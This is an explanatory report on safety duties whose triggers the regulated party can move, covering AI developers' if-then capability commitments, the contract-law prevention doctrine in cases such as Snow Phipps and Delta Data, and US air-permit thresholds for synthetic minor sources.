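# Conditional safety commitments whose triggers the regulated party can influence

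## How a conditional obligation works and how its trigger can be moved

A conditional obligation is a duty that arises only if a stated event occurs or a stated condition holds. That event or condition is called the trigger. For example, a factory must fit stricter pollution controls once its emissions pass a certain tonnage, and a mining company must restore the land after it closes the mine. Some AI companies promise stronger safeguards if one of their models becomes able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Conditional obligations are attractive because nobody has to pay for an expensive precaution before there is reason to want it.

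The party that owes the duty can often influence the trigger. It can produce a little less, stop for a while, divide one project into two, or run the test that determines whether it has crossed the threshold. Some of these steps reduce the danger the rule was meant to address, but others remove the duty without reducing the danger.

### The parts of a conditional obligation

Suppose a café's lease requires the tenant to install a grease trap within sixty days if the kitchen serves more than 200 meals in a day. The trigger is the 201st meal, the duty is to install the trap, and the deadline is sixty days. Such a lease can easily omit two other terms: who decides whether the kitchen has passed 200 meals, and what ends the duty. If the tenant decides, using its own till records, the landlord relies on a party with a reason to undercount. If the duty lapses whenever the count falls back to 200,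 the tenant has an incentive to serve fewer meals for a week before the deadline.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, describes how conditional commitments work for AI. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, helped develop them in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to get them ready. The delay clause sets a deadline without a calendar date, since it requires the safeguards to exist before the dangerous model goes into use or, in stricter versions, before the model exists.

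Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" part a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person interactive advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes roughly define a substantial chance as above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model.

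Since tests are imperfect and a model can improve between them, the duty can also start early, when results suggest that the tripwire is near. Anthropic's first policy, which the primer quotes, scheduled a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model should not cross the tripwire between two tests.

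Companies publish such commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models before and during deployment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sixteen developers pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. These counts predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment.

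There are few outside checks on these commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits exist. Its predecessor's November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, cites a study of earlier voluntary promises in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Securing model weights is half of the duty in Karnofsky's example.

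### Why people who disagree can accept the same condition

Karnofsky presents the conditional commitment as a compromise. People who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect real safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect few obligations beyond testing. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, makes the same case in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. He argues that people who consider the dangers remote or bogus have no cause to object, because if they are right, the policy will require no interventions. He adds that the commitment changes behaviour before any trigger is met, because managers who see that missing safeguards could one day delay a new model start hiring for security now.

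The compromise depends on a trigger that both camps would recognise when it was met, but in practice this has been less clear. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model was over a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* (February 2026) that there is a potentially vast "grey zone" between being unable to show that the risk is low and being able to convince people that it is high. In that zone the two camps disagree again, now about whether the condition has been met.

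### Activity, cessation and status triggers

A party meets an activity trigger by doing something, or doing enough of it, as the café does when it serves its 201st meal. It meets a cessation trigger by permanently stopping something, as a tenant does by moving out, and must then repaint the flat. With a status trigger, the duty lasts only as long as a condition holds. For example, a driver must insure a car for as long as it is registered for the road.

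An activity trigger gives the regulated party a reason to do less, so the café takes out a few tables. A cessation trigger gives it a reason to avoid finishing completely. A tenant who already lives elsewhere may leave a bed in the old flat and keep paying rent as long as that costs less than hiring a painter. Pausing avoids both triggers, because it keeps a busy plant under its threshold and keeps a stopped one from counting as closed. The owner of an idle coal mine can postpone the clean-up this way.

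With a status trigger, the party gains by letting the condition lapse or by finding that it has lapsed. The "escape clauses" in AI frameworks contain such conditions. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests wording that lets a developer stop adhering to a commitment if someone not bound by it comes close to building more capable models. Painter describes a more demanding version, in which a developer that carries on must also notify the authorities, press for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the risk is now imminent. Anthropic's current policy instead sets conditions for taking on an obligation. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company will adopt certain stronger mitigations only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.

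### Ways to move a trigger

The simplest way for a regulated party to avoid a trigger is to reduce the regulated activity. Under US air-pollution rules, a plant can accept a permit with enforceable limits on its operation to stay below the threshold for stricter review. Pausing the activity also works temporarily, but the party can still resume it.

A regulated party can avoid a trigger by splitting a total into parts that each fall below the threshold. Money launderers do this when they break a large sum into deposits too small to set off a bank's alert, a practice known as "smurfing". A party can also relabel an activity when a duty depends on how a word is defined. Amazon's framework, for example, promises not to deploy a model above a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the company does not commit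 to pausing development, and that "deployment" may not cover internal use, because some passages mention only public deployment. If the word excludes internal use, Amazon could use such a model throughout its own business without triggering the duty.

A company that controls the measurement need not change its activity at all. AI developers mostly design, run and interpret their own tests, and a model that seems to lack a capability may show it when a tester prompts it differently or gives it better tools. Loose wording adds to the latitude. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, complains that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leave much room for interpretation once the easy tests stop being informative. He proposes six more definite candidates:

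- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
- dramatically strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities;
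- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself.

He wants to attach a "limit eval" to each tripwire. This is the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use within a year or so, such as having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the real capability, but there would be no practical way left to show this, and the developer should then arguably act on the strong possibility that the model has crossed the tripwire.

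In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky describes what happened at Anthropic without such a backstop. He recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He had a reason to emphasize the pressure, since he was arguing for removing the commitment that caused it, but employees seldom volunteer such information about their employer's risk assessments.

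Finally, a company that wrote its own duty can replace the document that contains it, which a factory cannot do with a statute. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, and Anthropic lists four versions of its policy with effective dates between 24 February and 26 May 2026. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another called it misleading to present the end of the pause commitment as a natural extension of a living document. Karnofsky replied to the second commenter that a completely new kind of risk policy should be expected to change dramatically. He also warns in the post that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that turn out not to be good for safety. That is a decent reason to want policies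 that can change, but an outsider deciding how far to rely on one must still discount the promise by the chance that the company will withdraw it.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant earns 10 per unit of output, and a duty with a fixed cost of 120 applies once it makes 100 units a year. If the plant can make 110 units, it earns 1,100 − 120 = 980 by making them all and 990 by stopping at 99, so it stops at 99 and avoids the duty.

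| Capacity | Earnings at full output, with the duty | Earnings at 99 units | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 930 | 990 | stop at 99 |
| 110 | 980 | 990 | stop at 99 |
| 111 | 990 | 990 | no difference |
| 120 | 1,080 | 990 | accept the duty |
| 150 | 1,380 | 990 | accept the duty |

In general, if a unit earns *p*, the duty costs *D* and the threshold is *T* units, a plant accepts the duty when its capacity exceeds (*T* − 1) + *D*/*p*, here 99 + 12 = 111. A more expensive duty widens the range of capacities at which a plant limits its output to avoid the duty. At a cost of 500, every plant with a capacity from 100 to 148 would stop at 99 units.

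Economists call a threshold with a lump cost attached a notch, and the resulting cluster of people or firms beside it bunching. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) states the logic of the table as a formal assumption that those who stop at the notch have preferred levels not too far above it, up to a marginal case that is indifferent. The assumption is restrictive, though a standard economic model satisfies it. It also implies that no one will be just above the threshold (100 to 111 in the example), but real data usually show some there because people make mistakes and cannot adjust exactly.

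Public purchasing in Colombia shows how large the effect can be. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) plots the estimated values of competitive contracts against two legal thresholds. At or just below the lower threshold, for small purchases, the paper finds an excess of 49,631 procedures, or 86 percent of all procedures in the last five percent up to that threshold. Excluding the 12,561 exactly at the threshold, which the law allows, leaves an excess of 37,070. At the tender threshold, which is ten times higher, the excess is 3,157. Such clustering is good evidence that somebody is moving the value, but it does not by itself show whether the buyers purchased less, split one contract into several or recorded a lower estimate.

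A party that can influence a trigger does not always do so. *Adults in the room?* (2023) found no apparent bunching of small firms just below the size at which audits become mandatory. One possible reason is that when a duty costs little more than a single unit earns, hardly any plant gains by limiting its output to avoid the duty.

If the plant with a capacity of 110 can instead split into two companies of 55, it earns the full 1,100 with no duty, so it would pay up to 110 in legal fees to split. A plant with a capacity of 150, which would not gain by stopping at 99, would pay up to 120. Cutting output is worthwhile only for plants near the threshold, whereas splitting, if it is cheap, is worthwhile for much larger ones, which probably do more of the harm.

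Suppose each unit releases a kilogram of soot. If the plant stops at 99 units, it cuts its soot from 110 kilograms to 99. This is a modest gain, and it may be less than the duty would have achieved. A filter that caught half the soot, for example, would have left 55 kilograms. If the plant instead splits in two, the soot stays at 110 kilograms.

Suppose instead that the harm is soil contaminated by earlier production, and the duty is to clean it up. Stopping at 99 saves the owner the 120 but leaves the soil as it was. A third possibility is that the harm begins only at the threshold, as the drafters of AI tripwires hope. If a model just short of the capability could not seriously help a would-be attacker, a developer that stops training there removes all of the danger, while one that trains the model further and reports a lower test score leaves the danger in place.

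Avoidance means acting so that the trigger is not met and the duty does not arise. It is substantive if the harm the duty addresses also falls, and formal if it does not. Stopping at 99 is therefore substantive when the duty concerns soot and formal when it concerns old contamination. Classifying avoidance requires checking whether the act removes the harm that the duty addresses and how much of that harm is left, because the act alone and the company's motive are not enough to decide.

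## Contract law on a party that blocks its own condition

Contract lawyers call a trigger a condition. Courts have long dealt with people who owe something if an event occurs and then prevent it. Under the prevention doctrine in American law, a party whose breach stops a condition from occurring cannot use its absence as an excuse not to perform. For example, if a building owner must pay a builder once the architect certifies the work, and the owner persuades the architect to withhold the certificate, the owner must still pay.

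The rule is much narrower because it requires a breach. The owner broke a duty by interfering with the architect, but a company that cuts back or closes its business often has not.

### What the American rule requires

The usual wording of this rule is in section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981 and that courts often follow. Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints the section with its official comments. If the party that owes a conditional duty commits a breach, and that breach contributes materially to the failure of the condition, the duty can fall due even though the condition never occurred.

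The party can breach a written term or a duty that the court supplies. The most important supplied duty is that of good faith and fair dealing, which may require a party not to hinder the condition, or even to help bring it about. Suppose someone agrees to buy a house on condition that a bank approves a mortgage, then makes no reasonable effort to get the approval. The contract does not mention effort, but a court will read in a duty to make a reasonable effort, and the buyer is liable when the bank refuses. There is no breach, however, if the other party accepted the risk of such behaviour or if the behaviour was justifiable.

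Material contribution is easier to prove than ordinary causation because the claimant need not show that the condition would otherwise have occurred. In one official illustration, a man promises his future wife $100,000 if she survives him. Four years into the marriage he shoots her and himself, and she dies a day before he does. Her estate can recover the money without proving that she would have outlived him. The party in breach avoids liability only by showing that the condition would have failed anyway. For example, the seller of a mining lease who neglects to support an application for government approval owes nothing if he can show that the government would have refused on other grounds.

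### Snow Phipps v. KCake

In March 2020 Kohlberg, a private equity firm, agreed through a company called KCAKE to buy DecoPac, which supplies cake decorations to supermarket bakeries, for $550 million. Lenders had agreed to provide part of the money. As is usual in such deals, the sellers could force the buyer to complete the purchase only if the loan was available. When the pandemic reduced DecoPac's sales, Kohlberg therefore had a reason to let the loan fall through.

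According to Salerno, McDonald and Langston in *Delaware Court Orders Up Prevention Doctrine to Require Reluctant Buyer to Close*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Kohlberg prepared a very pessimistic sales forecast without consulting DecoPac's managers, sent it to the lenders and demanded better terms than those agreed. Kohlberg never sent the lenders the managers' own forecast, which it had dismissed seventeen minutes after receiving it. The lenders refused to renegotiate but were still willing to lend on the original terms. Kohlberg spent four days looking for other finance, then told the sellers on 8 April that it would not close, in part because it had no loan.

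The contract obliged Kohlberg to use "reasonable best efforts" to obtain the loan. In April 2021 the court held that Kohlberg had breached this obligation and that the breach had contributed materially to the lack of financing. Kohlberg argued that the lenders' commitment had expired under its own terms long before the trial. The court replied that Kohlberg "effectively ran out the clock" while the lenders stood ready, and ordered it to complete the purchase.

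Salerno and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from the order. The lenders had been willing to lend before the closing date, and comparable finance was available again when the court ruled. The court did not decide what should happen if a buyer's breach leaves the buyer with no finance at all. Excusing a condition makes a duty fall due but does not provide the money to perform it. The same difficulty would arise if a mining company owed a clean-up duty but had run out of assets.

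### Earn-outs and the Delta Data decision

An earn-out is part of the price of a business that the buyer pays later if the business meets a target. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Earnout Dispute Dismissed in Part in Delaware's CCLD* describes the incentive problem that arises because the buyer runs the business after the sale and may be able to influence whether it has to pay. Sellers therefore often ask the buyer to promise not to interfere.

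Delta Data bought Phoenix Systems, a software company, in March 2024. It agreed to pay the former owners $2,328,806.25, and up to the same amount again, if recurring revenue reached certain levels. A customer contract counted only if the customer had made a first payment by 31 March 2025. Delta Data made the former owners no promise about how it would collect customers' payments.

According to the sellers, one contract would have pushed revenue past the target. Delta Data invoiced the customer on 28 January 2025, with payment due on 29 March. The sellers allege that Delta Data then did not try to collect the money in time, told the customer that the invoice would be voided and that the customer need not pay, and dismissed Alexander Monica, the seller who had negotiated the contract. The customer did not pay by the deadline, and Delta Data refused to pay the earn-out.

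In *Monica v. Delta Data Software, Inc* (2026), Judge Winston of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the contract claims to proceed. The agreement had no terms on collecting payments, so the implied duty of good faith could fill the gap. She reasoned that the sellers could expect Delta Data not to deliberately avoid being paid, even if they could not expect it to make particular efforts to collect. The prevention doctrine requires a breach, and the alleged breach of this implied duty met that requirement.

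Merely failing to chase the invoice would probably not have been enough. Winston distinguished an earlier case in which the drinks company Mott's broke no implied duty by failing to promote a seller's products. She also relied on *Winshall v. Viacom* (2011), where the court said that a buyer breaches the duty of good faith if it purposefully pushes revenue out of the earn-out period, but not if it merely passes up a chance to increase the earn-out. A claim against another buyer survived dismissal because the sellers alleged that it had moved sales to a sister company to reduce what it owed them. Moving sales in this way resembles splitting or relabelling an activity to stay below a threshold.

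The Delta Data ruling only allowed the sellers' claim to survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that their facts are true and asks whether they could support a case, so the court has not found that the company did what the sellers allege. Delta Data can still offer its own account, including its argument that the customer may not have owed the money until later.

### The freedom to stop

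Delta Data kept the business running and allegedly turned a payment away. A company that shuts a business down is harder to hold liable. In one official illustration to section 245, the buyer of a manufacturing plant owes the seller a $100,000 bonus if first-year profits exceed a stated amount. Six months later the buyer sells the plant to someone who dismantles it. The buyer must pay the bonus only if failing to run the plant for a year breached the duty of good faith, and even then it can avoid paying by showing that profits would have fallen short anyway.

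Making a payment depend on an event is different from promising that the event will happen. For example, a cargo owner might agree to pay for carriage only if the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. If the ship calls at another port on the way, the shipowner loses the payment, but has breached the contract only if it also promised to sail directly.

The café tenant with the grease-trap clause has not promised to serve any particular number of meals. Removing a few tables does not breach the lease, so the landlord cannot ask a court to treat the 201st meal as served. The landlord would have a better case if the tenant had promised to run the café at full capacity, or if the tenant had served 230 meals and destroyed till records that the lease required it to keep.

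A party that wants protection against a shutdown therefore needs a separate promise to continue or to make reasonable efforts. The law firm Cadwalader advises sellers to consider asking for an express promise to work towards the target (*Delaware Court Refuses to Enforce Earn-Out Condition Allegedly Frustrated by Buyer*, 2026). The wording of such a promise can also limit what the buyer owes. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the former stockholders of a medical device company complained that the buyer had not made the "commercially reasonable efforts" it had promised. The court reversed a ruling that the buyer had breached an implied duty. As Winston explains, the clause expressly allowed the buyer to adjust its efforts to later developments, so there was no gap for an implied duty to fill.

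Sometimes a court can help the disappointed party without finding a breach, by reading the condition as setting only the time of payment. In an Open Casebook illustration, a mining company hires an engineer to help reopen a mine for $10,000, payable "as soon as the mine is in successful operation". The attempt fails and the company abandons the mine. It must still pay the engineer after a reasonable time, because a court will presume that the words fixed only when he would be paid. The result is different for the owner of an untested process who took $5,000 in advance and agreed to wait for another $15,000 on the same terms. He gets nothing more because he accepted the risk of failure.

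A mine owner might promise to restore land "when the mine closes." If closure only sets the date for the work, a court could require the work after a reasonable time even if the owner never formally closes the mine. If closure is a condition of the duty to restore, an owner who has no duty to close the mine can avoid the work by leaving the mine idle.

### German, French and English rules

Under section 162 of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, a condition counts as having occurred if the party that would lose by it prevents it contrary to good faith. No separate breach is required. Conversely, a condition counts as not having occurred if the party that would gain by it brings it about contrary to good faith. This second rule matters for status triggers, since a company should not escape a continuing duty by engineering the event that ends it. The good-faith test still allows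 ordinary business decisions. A company that closes a loss-making plant is in a much stronger position than one that closes it for a week to avoid a payment.

Article 1304-3 of the French Civil Code, introduced by the 2016 reform of contract law, treats a condition on which a duty depends as fulfilled if the party with an interest in its failure prevented it. The article does not mention breach or good faith, so on its wording it is broader than the American or German rule.

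Article 1304-2 voids an obligation whose condition depends solely on the debtor's will, such as "I will pay you if I choose to". A party that has knowingly performed the obligation cannot rely on the nullity afterwards. American lawyers call such a promise illusory. Once the obligation is void, the debtor owes nothing, so the rule does not help the person who was relying on it and is mainly a reason to draft a better condition.

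Most safety triggers involve more than a bare choice whether to be bound. Closing a mine or keeping a factory below its threshold has its own costs and consequences, and French lawyers have traditionally distinguished such decisions from a bare choice. A promise to add safeguards "if we consider the model dangerous" is closer to a bare choice, but even a condition that depends on someone's judgement can have limits. In the American illustrations, an owner need not pay a builder if the owner's architect is honestly dissatisfied, even when other experts disagree. But if the architect never properly inspected the work, the court asks whether he ought to have been satisfied.

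English courts can no longer treat a blocked condition as fulfilled. Slaughter and May's *The Contract Prevails* (2025) reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach in *King Crude Carriers v. Ridgebury November*. The buyers' breach had prevented a condition for paying the deposits from being met. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Paying the price*, the sellers could claim damages for the breach but not the deposits as a debt. The parties' implied duty to cooperate, which Hausfeld's *King Crude* traces to *Mackay v Dick* (1881), remains uncontroversial.

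A party that sues for damages can generally recover only its own loss. This could be a serious weakness in a safety contract, because most of the harm may fall on neighbours or the public while the party entitled to sue loses very little.

### Permits and voluntary pledges

Under the *Restatement*, a condition must qualify a duty under an existing contract, according to the comments in Open Casebook. An authority that issues an air permit normally exercises a statutory power and does not obtain a promise that the plant will keep running, so an operator that shuts a production line to stay below a threshold breaks no such promise. A planning agreement under which a housing developer owes payments once a certain number of homes are occupied does have two parties, but the local authority would still need the developer's promise to build those homes before it could claim a breach.

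The doctrine would also produce odd results if regulators borrowed it. The sellers of a business want it to reach its earn-out target, but an air-pollution authority does not want a factory to reach 100 tons. If the authority treated every factory that deliberately stayed at 99 tons as having crossed the threshold, factories would lose their reason to emit less. The comparison works better when a company emits 110 tons and tampers with the monitor, much as the building owner interfered with the architect. The authority can deal with that by requiring companies to measure and report honestly, and enforcing that duty directly.

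Usually no one has given anything in return for a voluntary pledge, such as Anthropic's former commitment to pause. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain because someone reasonably relied on it, but the promise must be definite. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected a claim based on reliance in *World Energy v. Air Products*. The legal blog Delaware Litigation reports that the court did not consider daily messages about moving forward with a project a definite promise. A published safety policy can be much more specific, but someone who relied on it would still face the objection that the company had openly reserved the right to change it.

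A fraud claim would be harder still. In the Delta Data case, the sellers also alleged that two executives had promised to count the customer's contract even if the payment came late. Winston dismissed the fraud claim because breaking a promise was not enough to show fraud, and the sellers had given no specific facts to suggest that the executives never meant to keep their word.

An AI developer could put its safety commitment into a contract with a customer or a government and add a promise to run specified tests on a fixed schedule. If it then skipped a test that might have shown a dangerous capability, the other party could cite the breach to argue that the missing result should not excuse the developer from adding safeguards. If the developer instead stopped training the model before it became dangerous, it would not breach the contract, and the safeguards would be unnecessary.

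## Air permits: staying below the threshold for a major source

New Source Review, part of the US Clean Air Act, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution or changes an existing one in a way that significantly increases its pollution. The requirement applies above a set number of tons of pollution a year. A company may deliberately stay below that threshold, but for a new plant it must accept an enforceable limit, not just state that it intends to pollute less.

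### What a major source must do

The duties depend on whether the local air meets the national standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets for common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, fine particles and ozone. If it does, the owner of a new major source must show by modelling that the plant will not cause the area to exceed a standard, and must arrange to monitor the air. The plant must also meet an emission limit based on the "best available control technology". The permitting authority sets this limit case by case, based on the greatest reduction in emissions achievable given the energy, environmental and economic impacts, as the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed the brief in its lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centres.

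Where the air already fails a standard, the plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, which leaves much less room to argue about cost. The owner must also obtain pollution cuts elsewhere to offset what the plant adds. In both kinds of area, the owner needs the permit before construction begins.

In areas that meet the standards, the threshold is 100 tons a year for plants in 28 listed categories, which include large fossil-fuel boilers, oil refineries and cement works. EPA's regulation *40 CFR 52.21* (2011) counts a plant in these categories as major if it "emits, or has the potential to emit" that amount of a regulated pollutant. For all other plants the threshold is 250 tons. In areas that fail a standard, the threshold is normally 100 tons, and it is lower where the air is worst. These are short tons of 2,000 pounds.

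A plant below the threshold is a minor source. It usually still needs a construction permit from the state, but it avoids the modelling and the best-technology limit. These can require expensive equipment and add months of delay, so a plant that would emit 105 tons has a strong reason to get down to 99.

### Why the law counts potential emissions

Potential to emit is the most a plant could emit at full capacity, counting only enforceable limits. An authority deciding on a permit before construction has no actual emissions to measure. If it relied on the owner's plans, the owner could change them when demand rose, after the plant had been built without the controls that the permit would have required. Adding those controls later often costs more than building them in.

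EPA at first calculated a plant's potential emissions as if it had no pollution controls. A federal appeals court rejected this in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) and told the agency to include the effect of control equipment. EPA's revised rules of 1980 went further and took account of enforceable limits on how a plant operates. A plant that uses such limits to stay below the threshold is called a synthetic minor source.

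Suppose a company wants to build a boiler in a category where the threshold for a major source is 100 tons a year. At full output, the boiler emits 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. If it ran for all 8,760 hours in a year, it would emit 262,800 pounds, or 131.4 tons, so it is a major source. If its permit limits it to 6,600 hours a year, it could emit at most 198,000 pounds, or 99 tons, and it is a minor source.

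| What the company does | Hours that count | Potential to emit (tons a year) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets no limit | 8,760 | 131.4 | major |
| Plans to run 6,000 hours, with no limit in the permit | 8,760 | 131.4 | major |
| Accepts an enforceable cap of 6,600 hours | 6,600 | 99.0 | minor |
| Accepts an enforceable duty to run a control that removes half | 8,760 | 65.7 | minor |

How much the cap helps the neighbours depends on what the company would have done without it. If the boiler would have run all year, the cap removes 32.4 tons. If the company never needed more than 6,000 hours, the cap removes nothing now but prevents a later increase. Full review might have reduced emissions much more. According to an EPA manual quoted in the NAACP's brief, catalytic systems are often designed to remove over 90 percent of nitrogen oxides. With a 90 percent reduction, this boiler would emit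 about 13 tons even if it ran all year. The authority might not have required such a system, since it weighs the cost, but for a synthetic minor source it doesn't have to decide whether to require one.

### What makes a cap count

*Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, issued by two EPA officials (Hunt and Seitz, 1989), requires that a permit condition limiting a plant's potential to emit be enforceable in practice as well as in law. EPA's index of guidance on the subject includes the document, but court decisions in 1995 overturned its requirement that the federal government be able to enforce the limit. EPA has since accepted limits that only a state or local authority can enforce, as long as they work in practice.

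A permit that only states a maximum tonnage does not normally qualify. Hunt and Seitz rely on a case against Louisiana-Pacific, a maker of wood products, whose permit limited it to 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds a year. The judge refused to count these limits because it would be virtually impossible to verify the plant's emissions over a year. Limits on hours, fuel or output are easier to check against a company's purchasing, accounting and production records. The guidance therefore requires a limit on operation or production as well as on emissions, and a log that inspectors can examine.

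There are two narrow exceptions. If an authority cannot sensibly specify how control equipment should run, it may use a short-term emission limit, such as pounds per hour, with a continuous monitor on the chimney. If a painting or coating business uses too many products for a limit on gallons to make sense, it may calculate its emissions daily from the amount and content of each coating.

The limit must also cover a short period, generally no more than a month. In one of the guidance's examples, a boiler's permit limits its fuel to 250,000 gallons a month and its operation to 8,000 hours a year. The limit on hours does not count because it covers a whole year. A limit of 666 hours a month would count, although it comes to 7,992 hours a year and allows almost the same pollution.

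The boiler with the 6,600-hour cap shows why the period matters. If the cap applied to each calendar year, the boiler could run nonstop from 1 January to early October before exceeding it, and an inspector who suspected in March that this would happen could do nothing. The company could also run the boiler for 13,200 hours in a row by using one year's hours at the end of that year and the next year's at the beginning. It could then emit the full 131.4 tons within twelve consecutive months without breaking the cap.

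A monthly cap of 550 hours prevents this, as does a rolling annual cap, which the operator checks every month against the previous twelve months. Hunt and Seitz allow rolling caps only for plants whose production varies substantially and unpredictably, or that close for part of the year, and they rule out calendar-year caps entirely. All of this depends on honest records and on the plant running the same way when nobody is measuring, a weakness of any duty that relies on monitoring.

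### Permits that the company does not intend to keep to

A company could accept a strict cap, build quickly as a minor source, and ask for the cap to be lifted once the plant was running. Hunt and Seitz call this a sham permit. In their example, an existing major plant adds a 12.5-megawatt generating unit and accepts a limit of 240 hours a year, or ten days. The unit is designed for constant use, so EPA would not believe that the owner meant to leave it idle for the other 355 days.

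EPA treats such a permit as void from the start, which means that the company has built a major source without permission. The guidance lists the evidence that investigators should look for:

- an application for a major-source permit filed at about the same time as the minor one, or within the first year of operation;
- a loan application that promises the lender more output than the permit allows, or a project that would lose money at the permitted level;
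- reports to shareholders or regulators that forecast higher production;
- statements by the company's representatives about how they plan to run the plant.

The company writes most of these documents for readers other than the permit office. A company that tells the permit office its plant will run for ten days a year has to tell its bank something different, and it will find the bank's file hard to explain away later.

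Some companies accept a cap in good faith and later find that they need more hours. If relaxing the cap would make the plant major, the regulations require the plant to go through review as though construction had not yet begun. The boiler's owner could ask for 8,760 hours in its third year, but would then have to meet the best-technology limit. This removes most of the gain from accepting a low cap temporarily, although the company can still use the plant in the meantime.

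### Splitting one project into several

A company could also divide a large plant into smaller ones on paper. The federal rules count polluting activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on adjoining or adjacent land, and are under common control. Two boilers on one site with emissions of 70 tons each count as one source of 140 tons, even if the company applies for their permits separately. The same is true if a second company owns one of the boilers but the same people control both.

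The same problem arises when the owner of an existing major plant changes it. A change triggers review if it adds a significant amount of pollution, which is 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides and for sulphur dioxide. An owner who replaces a burner, adding 30 tons, and enlarges a furnace six months later, adding another 30, has added 60 tons without either change reaching 40. Under a policy that EPA adopted in January 2009, permitting authorities should combine nominally separate changes that are "substantially related", technically or economically. Closeness in time alone is not enough, and EPA presumes that changes more than three years apart are separate. EPA soon suspended the policy to reconsider it, then confirmed it in a November 2018 notice, which appears in the agency's *New Source Review Policy and Guidance Document Index*.

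An owner can also gain by defining a project too broadly. EPA's 2020 rule on project emissions accounting lets an owner, at the first stage of the calculation, subtract the decreases within a project from the increases. Suppose a new furnace adds 60 tons and the owner retires an old heater that emitted 30. The project then counts as adding only 30 tons and needs no review. That is reasonable if the heater stays shut, but if nothing requires that, the owner can restart it later and the plant will emit 60 tons more than before.

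In May 2024 EPA proposed to close this gap. The proposal would have required the decreases to be enforceable, defined "project" in the regulations, and made companies keep more records. EPA did not finalise it before the administration changed in January 2025, so the 2020 rule remained in place.

### United States v. DTE Energy

For a change to an existing power plant, the trigger depends on a forecast. The owner compares the unit's actual emissions during an earlier 24-month period with the emissions it expects after the work. It may exclude any increase that the unit could have produced before the work and that is unrelated to the work, such as emissions from extra output to meet growing demand. The owner makes this calculation itself and, if the resulting increase is below 40 tons, can start work without a New Source Review permit.

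In 2010 DTE Energy, a Michigan utility, spent about $65 million overhauling one unit of its coal-fired plant at Monroe. It forecast that emissions would rise by thousands of tons a year, attributed the whole increase to demand for electricity, and concluded that it needed no permit. EPA sued. The trial judge ruled for DTE, holding that the agency could not challenge a forecast before emissions had risen.

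The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2013. It held that an operator does not need EPA's approval for its forecast but must follow the regulations in making it, and that EPA can sue an operator that does not follow them without waiting for emissions to rise. The trial judge then ruled for DTE a second time because emissions had still not increased. In January 2017 the appeals court reversed again, two to one. One judge in the majority reasoned that low emissions after the work did not excuse a faulty forecast before it. The other agreed only with the result, because she considered the court bound by its 2013 decision.

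That is a sensible result for a permit that a company must obtain before construction. A company being sued can hold its emissions down until the case ends, and if this were a complete defence, few companies would apply for a permit first. DTE's argument also has some force, because the review is meant to prevent increases in pollution and there had been none.

EPA moved towards DTE's position that December. Scott Pruitt, then its head, wrote in a memorandum that an operator forecasting its emissions could take into account its intention to manage them after the work. The agency would not substitute its own judgement for a forecast that followed the required procedure. It generally did not intend to sue unless emissions increased significantly afterwards.

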